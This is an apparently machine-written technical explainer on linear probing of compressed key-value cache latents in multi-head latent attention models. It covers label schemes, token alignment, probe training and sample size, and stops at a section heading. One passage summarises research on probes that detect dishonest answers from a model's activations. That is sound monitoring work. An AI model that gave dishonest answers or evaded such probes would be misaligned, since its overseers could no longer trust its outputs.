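# Linear probing of compressed key-value features and how to interpret probe accuracy

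## Keys, values and the compressed vector that a probe reads

Linear probing tests what information a neural network's internal vectors hold. A researcher keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from these vectors, such as a word's part of speech. If the probe predicts the label well on vectors it did not see in training, a weighted sum of the vectors' coordinates is enough to decode the label.

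Researchers usually train probes on the wide vectors that pass from one layer of a language model to the next. Many recent models also compute a much shorter vector for each piece of text they read, and store it for use when they process later text. A linear probe can test what information is decodable from this shorter vector, but its accuracy needs careful interpretation. A probe can score well just because nearly all the labels are the same. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, that a model may never use the information a probe finds in it.

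### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both modules add their output to the vector and leave the earlier contents in the sum. After layer $\ell$ a token's vector is therefore

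$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's entry in the lookup table and the other terms are the outputs of the modules so far. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made it the starting point for analysing transformers, since it lets a researcher treat every module as reading from and writing to one shared vector.

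An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's vector $h$ by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value:

$$q = W_Q h, \qquad k = W_K h, \qquad v = W_V h.$$

To update token $t$, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $t$. A softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, gives the weights for a sum of values:

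$$a_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, v_j.$$

Here $d_h$ is the width of the head. The key determines how much weight a token receives from later tokens, and the value determines what the head passes on to them. For instance, a head that links pronouns to names would need keys that distinguish names from other words.

### Why the cache grows with the text

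A model generates text one token at a time, and each new query uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Those keys and values never change, because a token cannot attend to later tokens, so the model computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. With $L$ layers and $n_h$ heads of dimension $d_h$ per layer, the cache stores $2 \cdot L \cdot n_h \cdot d_h$ numbers per token and grows in proportion to the length of the text.

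Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, caches eight keys and eight values of width 128 per layer for each token, which comes to 73,728 numbers, or 144 KiB at two bytes each. Szecsenyi, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Transformer-FSQ* that the model's weights leave room to cache only about 5,000 tokens on a graphics card with 16 GiB of memory. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, a text of 200,000 tokens needs 21 GiB of cache, 6.6 times the size of the weights.

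Qwen3-8B already uses grouped-query attention to make its cache smaller. It has 32 query heads but only eight sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set. The cache holds fewer keys and values, but they are still ordinary ones.

### Multi-head latent attention, step by step

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) goes further. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it with its model DeepSeek-V2 in 2024 and kept it for the successor, whose equations appear in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The first step is a down-projection. A learned matrix with far fewer rows than columns maps the token's vector $h$ to the compressed latent:

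$$c_{KV} = W_{DKV}\, h.$$

All heads share this one vector. In the second step, up-projections rebuild a content key and a value for each head $i$:

$$k_i^{C} = W_{UK}^{i}\, c_{KV}, \qquad v_i = W_{UV}^{i}\, c_{KV}.$$

The model can discard these after use, since it can always rebuild them from $c_{KV}$. In the third step it computes a small additional key directly from $h$, bypassing the latent, and attaches it to every head's content key:

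$$k^{R} = \mathrm{RoPE}(W_{KR}\, h), \qquad k_i = [\,k_i^{C};\, k^{R}\,].$$

RoPE stands for rotary position embedding. It rotates pairs of coordinates through angles that grow with the token's position, so that the dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on the distance between the two tokens. Each query likewise has a content part and a rotary part. The score that enters the softmax is the sum of two comparisons, one of content and one that takes account of position:

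$$\frac{q_i^{C} \cdot k_i^{C} + q_i^{R} \cdot k^{R}}{\sqrt{d_h + d_R}},$$

with $d_R$ the width of the rotary key. The cache holds $c_{KV}$ and $k^R$, and nothing else.

Why a separate key for position? The answer lies in a shortcut that Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) explain in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*. The content comparison can be rearranged as

$$q_i^{C} \cdot \left(W_{UK}^{i}\, c_{KV}\right) = \left((W_{UK}^{i})^{\top} q_i^{C}\right) \cdot c_{KV}.$$

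The model can therefore merge the up-projection into the query matrix ahead of time and compare queries directly with the stored latents. Applying the rotation to the content keys would prevent this, because it would insert a matrix between the query matrix and the up-projection that varies with the distance between tokens, so no single merged matrix would work for every pair. DeepSeek avoids the problem by applying the rotation to a separate, narrow key instead.

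In DeepSeek-V2, the latent is four times as wide as a head ($d_c = 4d_h$) and the rotary key is half as wide as a head ($d_R = d_h/2$), so each layer caches $4.5\,d_h$ numbers per token. With heads of width 128, this is 512 + 64 = 576 numbers. Ordinary attention with the same 128 heads would cache a key and a value for each head, or 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers.

| Design, with heads of width 128 | Numbers cached per token and layer | Count |
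|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, 128 heads | $2 \cdot n_h \cdot d_h$ | 32,768 |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 sets of keys and values | $2 \cdot 8 \cdot d_h$ | 2,048 |
| MLA | $d_c + d_R$ | 576 |

MLA thus stores 57 times fewer numbers than ordinary attention with the same heads. The saving over grouped-query attention is smaller but more relevant in practice, since few large models still cache a full set of keys and values. DeepSeek-V2 stores 34,560 numbers per token across its 60 layers. At 128,000 tokens, its cache takes up 8.8 GB, compared with 41.9 GB for Llama-3-70B, which uses grouped-query attention, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026).

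DeepSeek reported that MLA performed better than ordinary attention despite compressing keys and values into a small latent vector. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising. They suspect that the separate rotary key accounts for the gain, but point out that nobody had published an experiment isolating its effect. Good overall performance also doesn't show which properties of a token the latent vector keeps, which is what probing is meant to find out.

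### What the equations imply for a probe

A linear probe computes weighted sums. For any set of weights $w$ on the latent,

$$w \cdot c_{KV} = w \cdot (W_{DKV}\, h) = (W_{DKV}^{\top}\, w) \cdot h,$$

so every linear probe on $c_{KV}$ is also a linear probe on the full vector $h$, with a restricted choice of weights. In Kimi-VL, an open model that uses MLA, the restriction is from 2,048 dimensions to 512. The down-projection can discard linearly decodable information or keep it, but it cannot add any. If a probe on the latent nevertheless beats a probe on the full vector on new data, the likely reason is that the shorter vector gives the probe fewer weights to overfit.

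The heads' content keys and values are also linear functions of $c_{KV}$. A linear probe therefore tests whether $c_{KV}$ contains information in a form that the model's next step could use, but not whether any head uses it.

Normalisation is one architectural detail that affects what a probe result means. The $h$ in these equations is the residual stream after the layer has rescaled it to a standard size, and models usually rescale the latent once more before storing it. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Kvedaras and Rasymas, 2026), which converts one model's caches into another's, distinguishes the raw output of the down-projection from the normalised vector in the cache. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026), which probes the latent of a 114-million-parameter model, includes the normalisation in its definition of $c_{KV}$. The two versions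 differ by fixed weights on the coordinates and by a scale factor that varies from token to token. A probe can compensate for the weights but not for the scale factor, so the nesting of probes described above holds exactly only for the raw version.

What the latent contains also depends on the layer. If the model's first layer uses MLA, its latent depends only on the token, because no attention has yet brought in context. Kvedaras and Rasymas computed the first-layer latent of all 163,840 vocabulary entries and matched each cached latent to its nearest entry to recover the token. When they passed the recovered tokens to the receiving model, its recall of a six-digit access code from texts of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens rose from 9% to 99%. A probe for token identity should therefore be expected to succeed at this layer. A probe for grammatical role can succeed there only as far as the word alone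 predicts its role, because the latent for "run" is the same whether the word is a noun or a verb.

The equations do not guarantee that $c_{KV}$ holds only content and $k^R$ only position. From the second layer on, $h$ contains the output of earlier attention, which may carry traces of position, and the down-projection need not remove them. Some models also have no rotary signal to separate. Kimi-Linear's MLA layers leave the extra key unrotated, and GLM-5.3-Flash has no rotary part.

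MLA is now common among open models, though often in altered form. Kvedaras and Rasymas, who checked the published configurations in November 2026, report that Kimi-K2.6 and Mistral Large 3 use it in every layer. Kimi-K3 uses it in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 keep a fixed-size summary of the whole text, so they store no vector per token for a probe to read. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a cache that merges the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, so a token with a label such as "this token is a verb" no longer has its own stored vector. *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that computes one wide latent from each token's initial vector, shares it across all layers, and adds a narrow latent at each layer for what the context contributes. Anyone reporting a probe result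 for such a model would have to state which latent the probe read.

### Other compressed key-value features

The phrase "compressed key-value features" can also refer to vectors that engineers derive from the cache of a trained model. Methods that shrink the cache by dropping tokens that seem unimportant, or by storing each number in fewer bits, don't produce such vectors. The vectors that remain have the same coordinates as before, apart from some rounding error, so a probe for the original keys still applies and there is no new feature space to study.

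Low-rank projection does create one. *BELT* (2026) gives the standard form: a product of two thin matrices approximates a head's key matrix, and the same goes for its value matrix. For keys, with $r$ smaller than the width of the head,

$$W_K \approx W_K^{\mathrm{up}}\, W_K^{\mathrm{down}}, \qquad k' = W_K^{\mathrm{down}}\, h \in \mathbb{R}^{r}.$$

The model then caches $k'$ in place of the key. This resembles MLA, but DeepSeek's models learn the down-projection together with their other weights, whereas here an engineer fits it afterwards to a model trained with full keys and values. Which directions the projection preserves depends on the objective used to fit it. Benfenati, Risso and colleagues (2026), in *Don't be so Stief!*, criticise the usual practice of approximating the keys and values themselves, and choose projections that best preserve the output of the whole layer. Two compressed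 caches of the same size, from the same model, could therefore give different probe results.

Changing the format of the cache need not lose information, though reducing the rank can. Meng, Yao and Zhang (2025) show in *TransMLA* that, rotary positions aside, any grouped-query layer can be rewritten in MLA form with a cache of the same size. For the keys of Qwen2.5-7B, this replaces 512 stored numbers with 512 others. If the original key matrix has full rank, the new numbers are an invertible mixture of the old ones, so a linear probe could in principle do equally well on either.

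Rounding can also be combined with a change of coordinates. The method of Szecsenyi and colleagues applies a learned linear map to the residual stream, then rounds each resulting coordinate to one of 16 levels. The cache holds only these codes, from which the model reconstructs all keys and values. The codes form their own feature space because of the learned map, and their low precision is incidental for probing.

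Other methods use sparse codes. *Lexico* (2024) approximates each key or value as a combination of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, $k \approx D y$, where most entries of $y$ are zero. A greedy search selects the vectors, and the cache stores only their indices and coefficients. *FAD-KV* (2026) speeds up the search and keeps the dictionary at a fixed size by replacing entries that are no longer used. *S3-Attention* (2026) gets its codes from a sparse autoencoder trained on keys. This network learns both the dictionary and a fast way to choose vectors from it.

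The sparse code $y$ is compressed in the sense that it takes less storage than the key it represents, because most of its entries are zero. The vector a probe reads is often much longer than the key. Because the selection step is nonlinear, the nesting between probes on $c_{KV}$ and probes on the full vector no longer applies, and a linear probe may decode a property from $y$ that no linear probe could decode from the key.

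## Turning four properties of a token into labelled tasks

*Holmes*, a benchmark of more than 200 probing datasets by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, defines a dataset as texts with labels for one specific aspect of language. A researcher has to decide how to label the tokens before training a probe, and that choice largely determines what a high score can mean. For instance, "grammatical role" can stand for seven classes or for 37.

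### Token identity

The simplest task is to recover the token itself. Each entry in the model's vocabulary is a class, and the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, supplies the labels automatically and without errors. In the small model that S and colleagues probe, this gives 32,768 classes. One word can have several entries. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) note in *What do tokens know about their characters* that in models of the GPT family, the space before a word is part of the token. "Rose" at the start of a text and "Rose" after a space are therefore separate classes, and "rose" adds two more.

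Most of these classes never occur in a sample of ordinary size. S and colleagues take 12,800 token positions from 100 story passages and train on 80% of them. Those 10,240 examples can cover at most 10,240 classes, so at least 69% of the vocabulary has no training example. The real share must be much higher, because words like "the" take up many of the positions. A probe cannot learn a class that is missing from its training data, so its accuracy here reflects performance on the common tokens of simple stories rather than on the whole vocabulary. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, make this restriction explicit in their grammatical and semantic tasks by keeping only classes with at least 100 training and 10 test examples.

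Success at this task means that a linear classifier can separate the latents of different tokens. This is expected in the first layer, where the latent depends only on the token. In later layers, it means that the classifier can still identify the token after attention has added context. S and colleagues separately test next-token prediction, using the same 32,768 classes. The label in that task is a token the model has not yet read, so even the best possible probe would often be wrong.

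### Syntactic role: tags and relations

A part-of-speech tag describes what kind of word a token is, and a dependency relation describes what the word does in its sentence. Researchers have probed for part-of-speech tags more than for any other property, according to Waldis and colleagues' review of 274 studies.

The number of tags depends on the scheme. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists 17 for Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates many languages in one format, and 36 core tags for the Penn Treebank, an older scheme for English. The Penn tags separate "eat", "ate" and "eaten", while Universal Dependencies tags all three as verbs. S and colleagues use seven classes, and Wang and colleagues use 16, the Universal Dependencies set without punctuation. Scores on different tag sets are not comparable, because once two classes are merged, mistaking one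 for the other no longer counts as an error.

To label dependency relations, annotators draw each sentence as a tree. One word is the root, and every other word attaches to a head word by a named relation such as subject or object (*Universal Dependencies v2*, 2020). *Universal Dependency Relations* (Universal Dependencies) lists 37 relations. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe et al.) compares "the army completely destroyed the city" with "the army's complete destruction of the city". "Army" and "city" are nouns in both, but they are subject and object in the clause and modifiers of "destruction" in the noun phrase. A probe could name every part-of-speech tag correctly and still have no information about who did what to whom.

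A relation involves two words, so a probe can take vectors from both or from only one. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) uses vectors from both words to predict the relation between them. Wang and colleagues predict a token's relation to its head from the token's vector alone. The one-vector version is the right one for a cache because it tests whether a single stored latent carries the word's role.

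A probe may predict part-of-speech tags from spelling rather than grammar. Kaushal and Mahowald trained small classifiers to detect whether a token contains a given letter from the token's entry in the model's lookup table. For GPT-J, the classifiers reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 94 out of 100, compared with about 48 for random vectors. Letters also correlate with parts of speech. About 12% of American English words contain a "y", compared with 85% of adverbs. A probe that finds adverbs may therefore be detecting the spelling "-ly".

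### Entity status

The entity task can be a yes/no question or a choice among types. S and colleagues use two classes. *What does DeepSeek's attention bottleneck actually keep*, a post by one of them, describes the task as deciding whether the token is part of a character's name. That wording excludes street names, which usually count as entities. Jurafsky and Martin define a named entity as, roughly, anything a proper name can refer to. The most common types are people, organisations, locations and geo-political entities such as countries, and many schemes add dates and prices.

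Names often span several words, so the labels may also have to mark where a name begins. The standard scheme, BIO, puts B on the first word of a name, I on the rest of its words and O on all words outside names. With $n$ types this makes $2n+1$ classes, or nine for the four common types. The simpler IO scheme has no B, so it cannot separate two adjacent names of the same type.

Wang and colleagues discard all tokens outside names and keep three classes: person, organisation and location. Their probe only classifies the type of name, so a good score is no evidence about accuracy on the yes/no task of detecting whether a token belongs to a name.

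Labelling every word tagged as a proper noun as an entity is easy but inaccurate, because names can contain words with other tags. Universal Dependencies' *PROPN*, the project's guideline for the proper-noun tag, keeps the ordinary tags for words in a title, so in *Cat on a Hot Tin Roof* "Cat" is a common noun and "on" a preposition. The "7" in "Windows 7" is tagged as a number. In children's stories, someone also has to decide whether "Mom" is a name. S and colleagues do not state how they made their labels, so it is unclear how they handled such cases.

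Their model processes text from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's tales, and the post warns that this simplicity may inflate the entity results. If the same few names appear in both the training and test passages, a probe can succeed by recognising those tokens, even if the latent does not mark "character" as a property.

### Sentence boundary

A researcher can define the sentence-boundary label as "this token ends a sentence" or as "the next token starts one". The two definitions pick out nearly the same tokens in running text, but they differ at the end of a text, where the last token has no successor, and at line breaks, where the token before the new sentence may be the break itself. The labels can come from a treebank, which is a corpus that annotators have divided into sentences, or from a program that splits text by rule. The simplest rule counts every full stop, question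 mark and exclamation mark as the end of a sentence. It fails at abbreviations and in dialogue, where the last token of a sentence is often a closing quotation mark.

Under either definition, punctuation almost determines the label. A probe that recognises three or four tokens will be right almost everywhere, so a high score is weak evidence that the latent holds anything about sentence structure. Restricting the test to full stops makes the task harder, because the probe must then distinguish the end of a sentence from the end of an abbreviation. Another option is to move the label back one token, to the last word before the stop, which tests whether the latent encodes a prediction that the sentence is about to end.

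### From words to subword tokens

Annotators label words, but the cache stores vectors for tokens, and a tokeniser may split a rare name like "Okafor" into "Ok" and "afor". The usual method matches tokens to words by character position, giving each token the label of the word whose characters it covers. This doesn't settle how to handle a word split into several tokens.

Copying the label to every piece keeps all the vectors but gives long words more weight. Rare names split most often, so copying also raises the share of entity tokens. Labelling only one piece avoids this, and in a model that reads from left to right it should be the last. At "Ok" the model has not yet read "afor", and the token might just as well be the interjection. Ray Choudhury and Kalra instead average the vectors of all the pieces. For a linear probe with weights $w$ and a word of $m$ pieces,

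$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j\right) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w \cdot c_j,$$

so the score of the averaged vector is the average of the pieces' scores. This is a reasonable summary of the word. But the averaged vector is not in the cache, and a good result would not reveal which of the stored latents carries the information.

A single token can also cover two words of the treebank, because some tokenisers merge a full stop and a closing quotation mark. A dataset needs a rule for these tokens too, and the simplest is to drop them.

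### A passage with all its labels

The table labels an invented passage: "Rose Okafor ran up Elm St. to the back gate. Her dog barked and ran back." The passage has 18 words, counting the full stop that ends each sentence as a word, and a plausible tokeniser would split them into 20 tokens. When a word is split into several tokens, each gets the word's label. The dependency relations are those of Universal Dependencies, without subtypes.

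| No. | Token | Tag | Relation | Character's name? | Entity label | Ends a sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rose | PROPN | nsubj | yes | B-PER | no |
| 2 | Ok | PROPN | flat | yes | I-PER | no |
| 3 | afor | PROPN | flat | yes | I-PER | no |
| 4 | ran | VERB | root | no | O | no |
| 5 | up | ADP | case | no | O | no |
| 6 | Elm | PROPN | compound | no | B-LOC | no |
| 7 | St | PROPN | obl | no | I-LOC | no |
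| 8 | . | PROPN | obl | no | I-LOC | no |
| 9 | to | ADP | case | no | O | no |
| 10 | the | DET | det | no | O | no |
| 11 | back | ADJ | amod | no | O | no |
| 12 | gate | NOUN | obl | no | O | no |
| 13 | . | PUNCT | punct | no | O | yes |
| 14 | Her | PRON | nmod | no | O | no |
| 15 | dog | NOUN | nsubj | no | O | no |
| 16 | barked | VERB | root | no | O | no |
| 17 | and | CCONJ | cc | no | O | no |
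| 18 | ran | VERB | conj | no | O | no |
| 19 | back | ADV | advmod | no | O | no |
| 20 | . | PUNCT | punct | no | O | yes |

The treebank treats "St." as one word, so alignment gives its full stop, token 8, the tag of a proper noun and counts it as part of a place name. If the label is defined as "the next token starts a sentence", token 13 is still a "yes", but token 20 has no label unless the story continues.

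Suppose someone sees each token without its context and always gives the label that the token most often has in the passage.

| Task | Classes in the scheme | Classes in the passage | Right from the token alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token identity | 32,768 | 16 | 20 of 20 |
| Part-of-speech tag | 17 | 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Dependency relation | 37 | 13 | 17 of 20 |
| Character's name | 2 | 2 | 20 of 20 |
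| Entity label, four types | 9 | 5 | 19 of 20 |
| Ends a sentence | 2 | 2 | 19 of 20 |

The only errors are at "back", at the second "ran" and at the stop in "St." The short passage makes the method look better than it is, because 13 of its 16 different tokens occur only once. But Jurafsky and Martin report that giving every word its most frequent tag is also right about 92% of the time on newspaper English. A latent that held only the token's identity could therefore support good scores on the other three tasks. Later controls measure this directly, with baselines that use only the token. Uneven class counts can also raise accuracy. Because 18 of the 20 tokens do not end a sentence, a probe that always predicted "no" would be 90% accurate.

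### What later words decide

Annotators read the whole sentence before they label a word, but a left-to-right model computes the word's vector from only the text up to and including that word. In the example from de Marneffe et al., "the army" appears in both the clause and the noun phrase. If nothing else precedes it in either case, the two vectors for "army" are identical in every layer. The labels differ, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can get both right.

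More generally, let $x_1, \dots, x_t$ be the tokens up to the one in question and $y$ its label. No probe can exceed

$$\text{best possible accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{y} P(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\right],$$

the average probability of the likeliest label given the text so far. This limit applies to the residual stream as much as to the compressed latent, so errors of this kind are not evidence that compression lost anything.

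The period in "Elm St." is another case. After "Rose Okafor ran up Elm St.", the sentence could be over, and only the lower-case "to" that follows shows that it isn't. The problem is milder for tags, because the preceding words usually narrow the choice.

Some models learn to fill in masked tokens from the text on both sides, which *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) presents as an alternative to next-token prediction. Waldis and colleagues found that left-to-right models do worse than these models on probing tests, especially for word forms and syntax. Even left-to-right models with 70 billion parameters represented words less stably than two-sided models with 110 million. The missing right-hand context is a likely reason, though the two kinds of model also differ in other ways.

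One way around the limit is to probe a later token, such as the last one in the sentence, for the role of an earlier word. But this tests whether the information has moved to another position, not whether the word's own latent contains it.

### Errors in the labels

TinyStories has no part-of-speech tags, so researchers who want them must run an automatic tagger or pay annotators. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the best taggers are right on about 97% of English words, roughly the same as people. If a probe always recovered the true tag and the tagger were wrong on 3% of the test words, the probe's measured accuracy would be 97%.

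However, taggers make systematic errors. A probe trained on a tagger's output can learn to reproduce those errors and score above 97%. Such a score measures agreement with the tagger, so differences of a point or two near the top are hard to interpret, especially when a good tagger's 97% is only five points above the 92% achievable from the word alone.

Wang and colleagues avoid automatic tagging by using the English Web Treebank, a corpus with gold-standard annotation. Its text is web writing, which may differ from what the model usually processes. For a model tuned on children's stories, the treebank provides more reliable labels than automatically tagged stories would, but the text is less familiar to the model.

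### Test items on which the token is not enough

Jurafsky and Martin report that only 14–15% of the different words in two English corpora can take more than one tag, but these words make up 55–67% of running text. Most of them strongly favour one tag, so guessing each word's most common tag is still right 92% of the time. If the same rate held for the 2,560 validation positions of S and colleagues, this guess would be wrong at about 200 of them. A probe could miss all of these and still score about 92%, so it makes sense to collect such cases on purpose.

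The best items put the same token in two contexts that require different labels. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of "back" with six different tags, and of "Washington" with different entity types. The other pairs below are invented.

| Token | One label | Another label | Do earlier words decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| back | "a small building in the back" (noun) | "Dave began to back toward the door" (verb) | yes |
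| Pepper | "Who barked? Pepper did." (name) | "What made you sneeze? Pepper did." (common noun) | yes |
| Washington | "Washington was born into slavery" (person) | "Washington went up 2 games to 1" (team) | no |
| . | "She saw Dr. Lee." (first stop, no boundary) | "She saw Tim. Lee ran." (first stop, boundary) | yes |

The token must be exactly the same in both contexts, including its capitalization and any space before it. This rules out many obvious pairs, such as the girl Rose and a rose. "Pepper" works at the start of a sentence, where the capital letter doesn't reveal the label. The preceding text must also determine the label, because a left-to-right model has no access to later words. The "Washington" pair therefore works only if the preceding text makes clear who or what is meant. If each token appears equally often with both labels, guessing from the token alone will be right half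 the time.

The pair with full stops has a weakness, because a probe could pass it by detecting traces of the previous token, "Dr" or "Tim", in the stop's latent. Those traces provide more information than the stop alone, but a list of abbreviations would be enough to label the stops. Abbreviations that can also end a sentence, such as "St." and "p.m.", would make a stricter test, but the correct label then often depends on the next word.

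Ray Choudhury and Kalra instead remove easy items from existing test sets. They found that many test items already occur in the training data. If "Google" appears there only as an organisation, a classifier can memorise the answer, so they drop such items. They keep "Google" if it is also labelled as a non-entity in the training data, where it means the search engine. This filter needs no new annotation, but it also keeps words that never occurred in training, which test generalisation to new vocabulary rather than the use of context. Ambiguous words that occur in training with both labels test the use of context more directly.

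## Training and validating the linear classifier

Once the texts are labeled, the researcher divides them into training, validation, and test sets. The researcher fits the probe's weights on the training set, compares settings on the validation set, and reports the score on the test set. In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) uses 60% of the items for training and 20% each for validation and testing. The researcher should not use the test set until every other choice is final.

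### Recording the vectors

The frozen model processes each text once, and the researcher records one vector per token at a fixed layer and point in the computation. For MLA, specifying that point means stating whether the vector is the raw output of the down-projection or the normalised version in the cache.

The tokenised input also needs checking. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes code that tokenised an already formatted prompt, which duplicated the marker that opens a text. The resulting probe on Mistral-7B was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.534. (AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) Removing the duplicate marker changed both the AUROC and the choice of layer.

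The next step is to standardise each coordinate $x_j$ of the vector:

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation in the training set. The same two numbers rescale the validation and test vectors, so no information from those sets enters the fit. Standardising does not change which predictions a linear probe can make, because the weights could absorb it. It matters because the fitting procedure penalises large weights, and a coordinate with small values would need a large one.

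### The formula and the loss

The usual probe is softmax regression. Each class $c$ has a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$, and the probe assigns it the probability

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot z + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'} \cdot z + b_{c'})}.$$

With two classes this reduces to logistic regression, which needs only one weight vector. Training on $N$ tokens with labels $y_i$ minimises

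$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid z_i) + \lambda \sum_c \lVert w_c \rVert^2.$$

The first term is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The second term is the weight penalty, also called L2 regularisation, which limits how closely the probe can fit chance patterns in the training set.

Researchers use the validation set to choose $\lambda$. Vera tries seven penalty strengths, keeps the one with the best validation AUROC and reports the test result only for that one. When data are scarce, cross-validation can replace the separate validation set. The researcher divides the training data into parts, or folds, and holds out each in turn. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) chooses among three strengths this way, refits the probe on the whole training set and evaluates it once on held-out data.

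A comparison between the latent and the residual stream needs a separate choice of the penalty $\lambda$ for each. In the small model of S and colleagues, the latent has 128 coordinates and the residual stream has 512, so a penalty that suits one may be too weak or too strong for the other. S and colleagues report validation accuracy and mention no separate test set. If they also chose settings on those validation tokens, their figures would be somewhat too high.

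Ridge regression is a faster alternative. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, encode each label as a row with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. They stack these rows into a matrix $Y$ and the vectors into a matrix $X$, and solve for all the weights at once:

$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^{\top} Y.$$

Ridge regression on a 128-dimensional latent requires inverting only a 128 × 128 matrix, regardless of the number of classes. However, squared error penalizes any deviation from the targets of one and zero, even when the correct class scores two. If three classes lie along a line, ridge regression may never predict the middle one, whereas softmax regression can. Probe scores from the two methods are therefore not interchangeable.

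### Why a linear probe, and what it misses

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) uses a linear classifier because a nonlinear one can reach high accuracy through complicated boundaries that match no single direction in the model's vectors. A linear classifier also suits MLA because the model itself applies linear up-projections to the latent.

A low score from a linear probe is ambiguous, because the information may be missing or just not linearly readable. Li and Subramani probed 25 models for a word's lemma (its dictionary form) and its inflection, such as tense or number. Linear accuracy on the lemma was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the first layers and then declined, falling from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large. The accuracy of a small neural network with 64 hidden units declined less, so some of the information was still there in nonlinear form. For inflection, the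 accuracy of both kinds of probe stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 in most languages.

Token identity resembles the lemma task, so a linear probe may understate how much information about token identity the deeper latents hold. The model could still use the information the probe misses, because the values carry it to later, nonlinear layers. A small nonlinear probe is a sensible second measurement, although its extra capacity also makes it more likely to fit noise.

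### How many examples a probe needs

A yes/no probe on the latent of S and colleagues has 128 weights, and a probe for their seven part-of-speech classes has 896. Token identity is a different matter:

$$128 \times 32{,}768 = 4{,}194{,}304 \text{ weights},$$

plus one offset per class. With 10,240 training positions, that is 410 weights per example. On the residual stream it is 16.8 million weights, or 1,638 per example.

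The yes/no probe can memorise little, since it could reproduce any labelling of 129 typical vectors but not of 10,240. The token probe depends much more on the penalty. Compressing the inputs first shrinks this probe. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reduces them to at most 200 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. These may not be the directions that separate tokens.

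The probe cannot learn to predict a token that has no training example, whatever penalty is used. In the ridge formula, that token's column is zero in $Y$ and therefore in $W$. In softmax regression, giving the token probability never reduces the cross-entropy loss. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of test positions whose token also occurs in the training set. If 5% of test positions hold tokens absent from the training set, accuracy is at most 95% even if the latent preserves every token perfectly, so this share should be reported with the accuracy.

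For yes/no tasks, positive examples are often scarcer than negative ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam from the vectors of Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used as few as one to ten positive examples and compared training sets with equally many negatives to sets with 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty. All test sets were half positive, and they averaged the results over ten random seeds.

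| Gain from the extra negatives | 1–10 positives | 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, AUROC | +0.045 | 0.000 |
| Spam, share caught at 1% false alarms | +0.093 | +0.015 |
| Dishonesty, AUROC | +0.055 | +0.007 |
| Dishonesty, share caught at 1% false alarms | +0.034 | +0.041 |

These figures are averages over the five best kinds of probe. The linear probes used a fixed penalty and weighted the loss so that both classes counted equally. The advantage of the extra negatives did not clearly carry over to a different kind of text. On spam text messages, they raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught by 0.031. Spam is also an easy concept for a large model.

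For names or sentence endings, the results suggest keeping all the negatives and weighting the loss, rather than discarding negatives until the classes balance. Sentence endings are not scarce, since 10,240 positions contain about a thousand of them at ten tokens per sentence. Place names in children's stories may well be scarce, and counting tokens can hide this because ten mentions of one town in one story amount to little more than a single example. Tyagi and Heimersheim's real examples, by contrast, were separate texts.

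### Splitting by document

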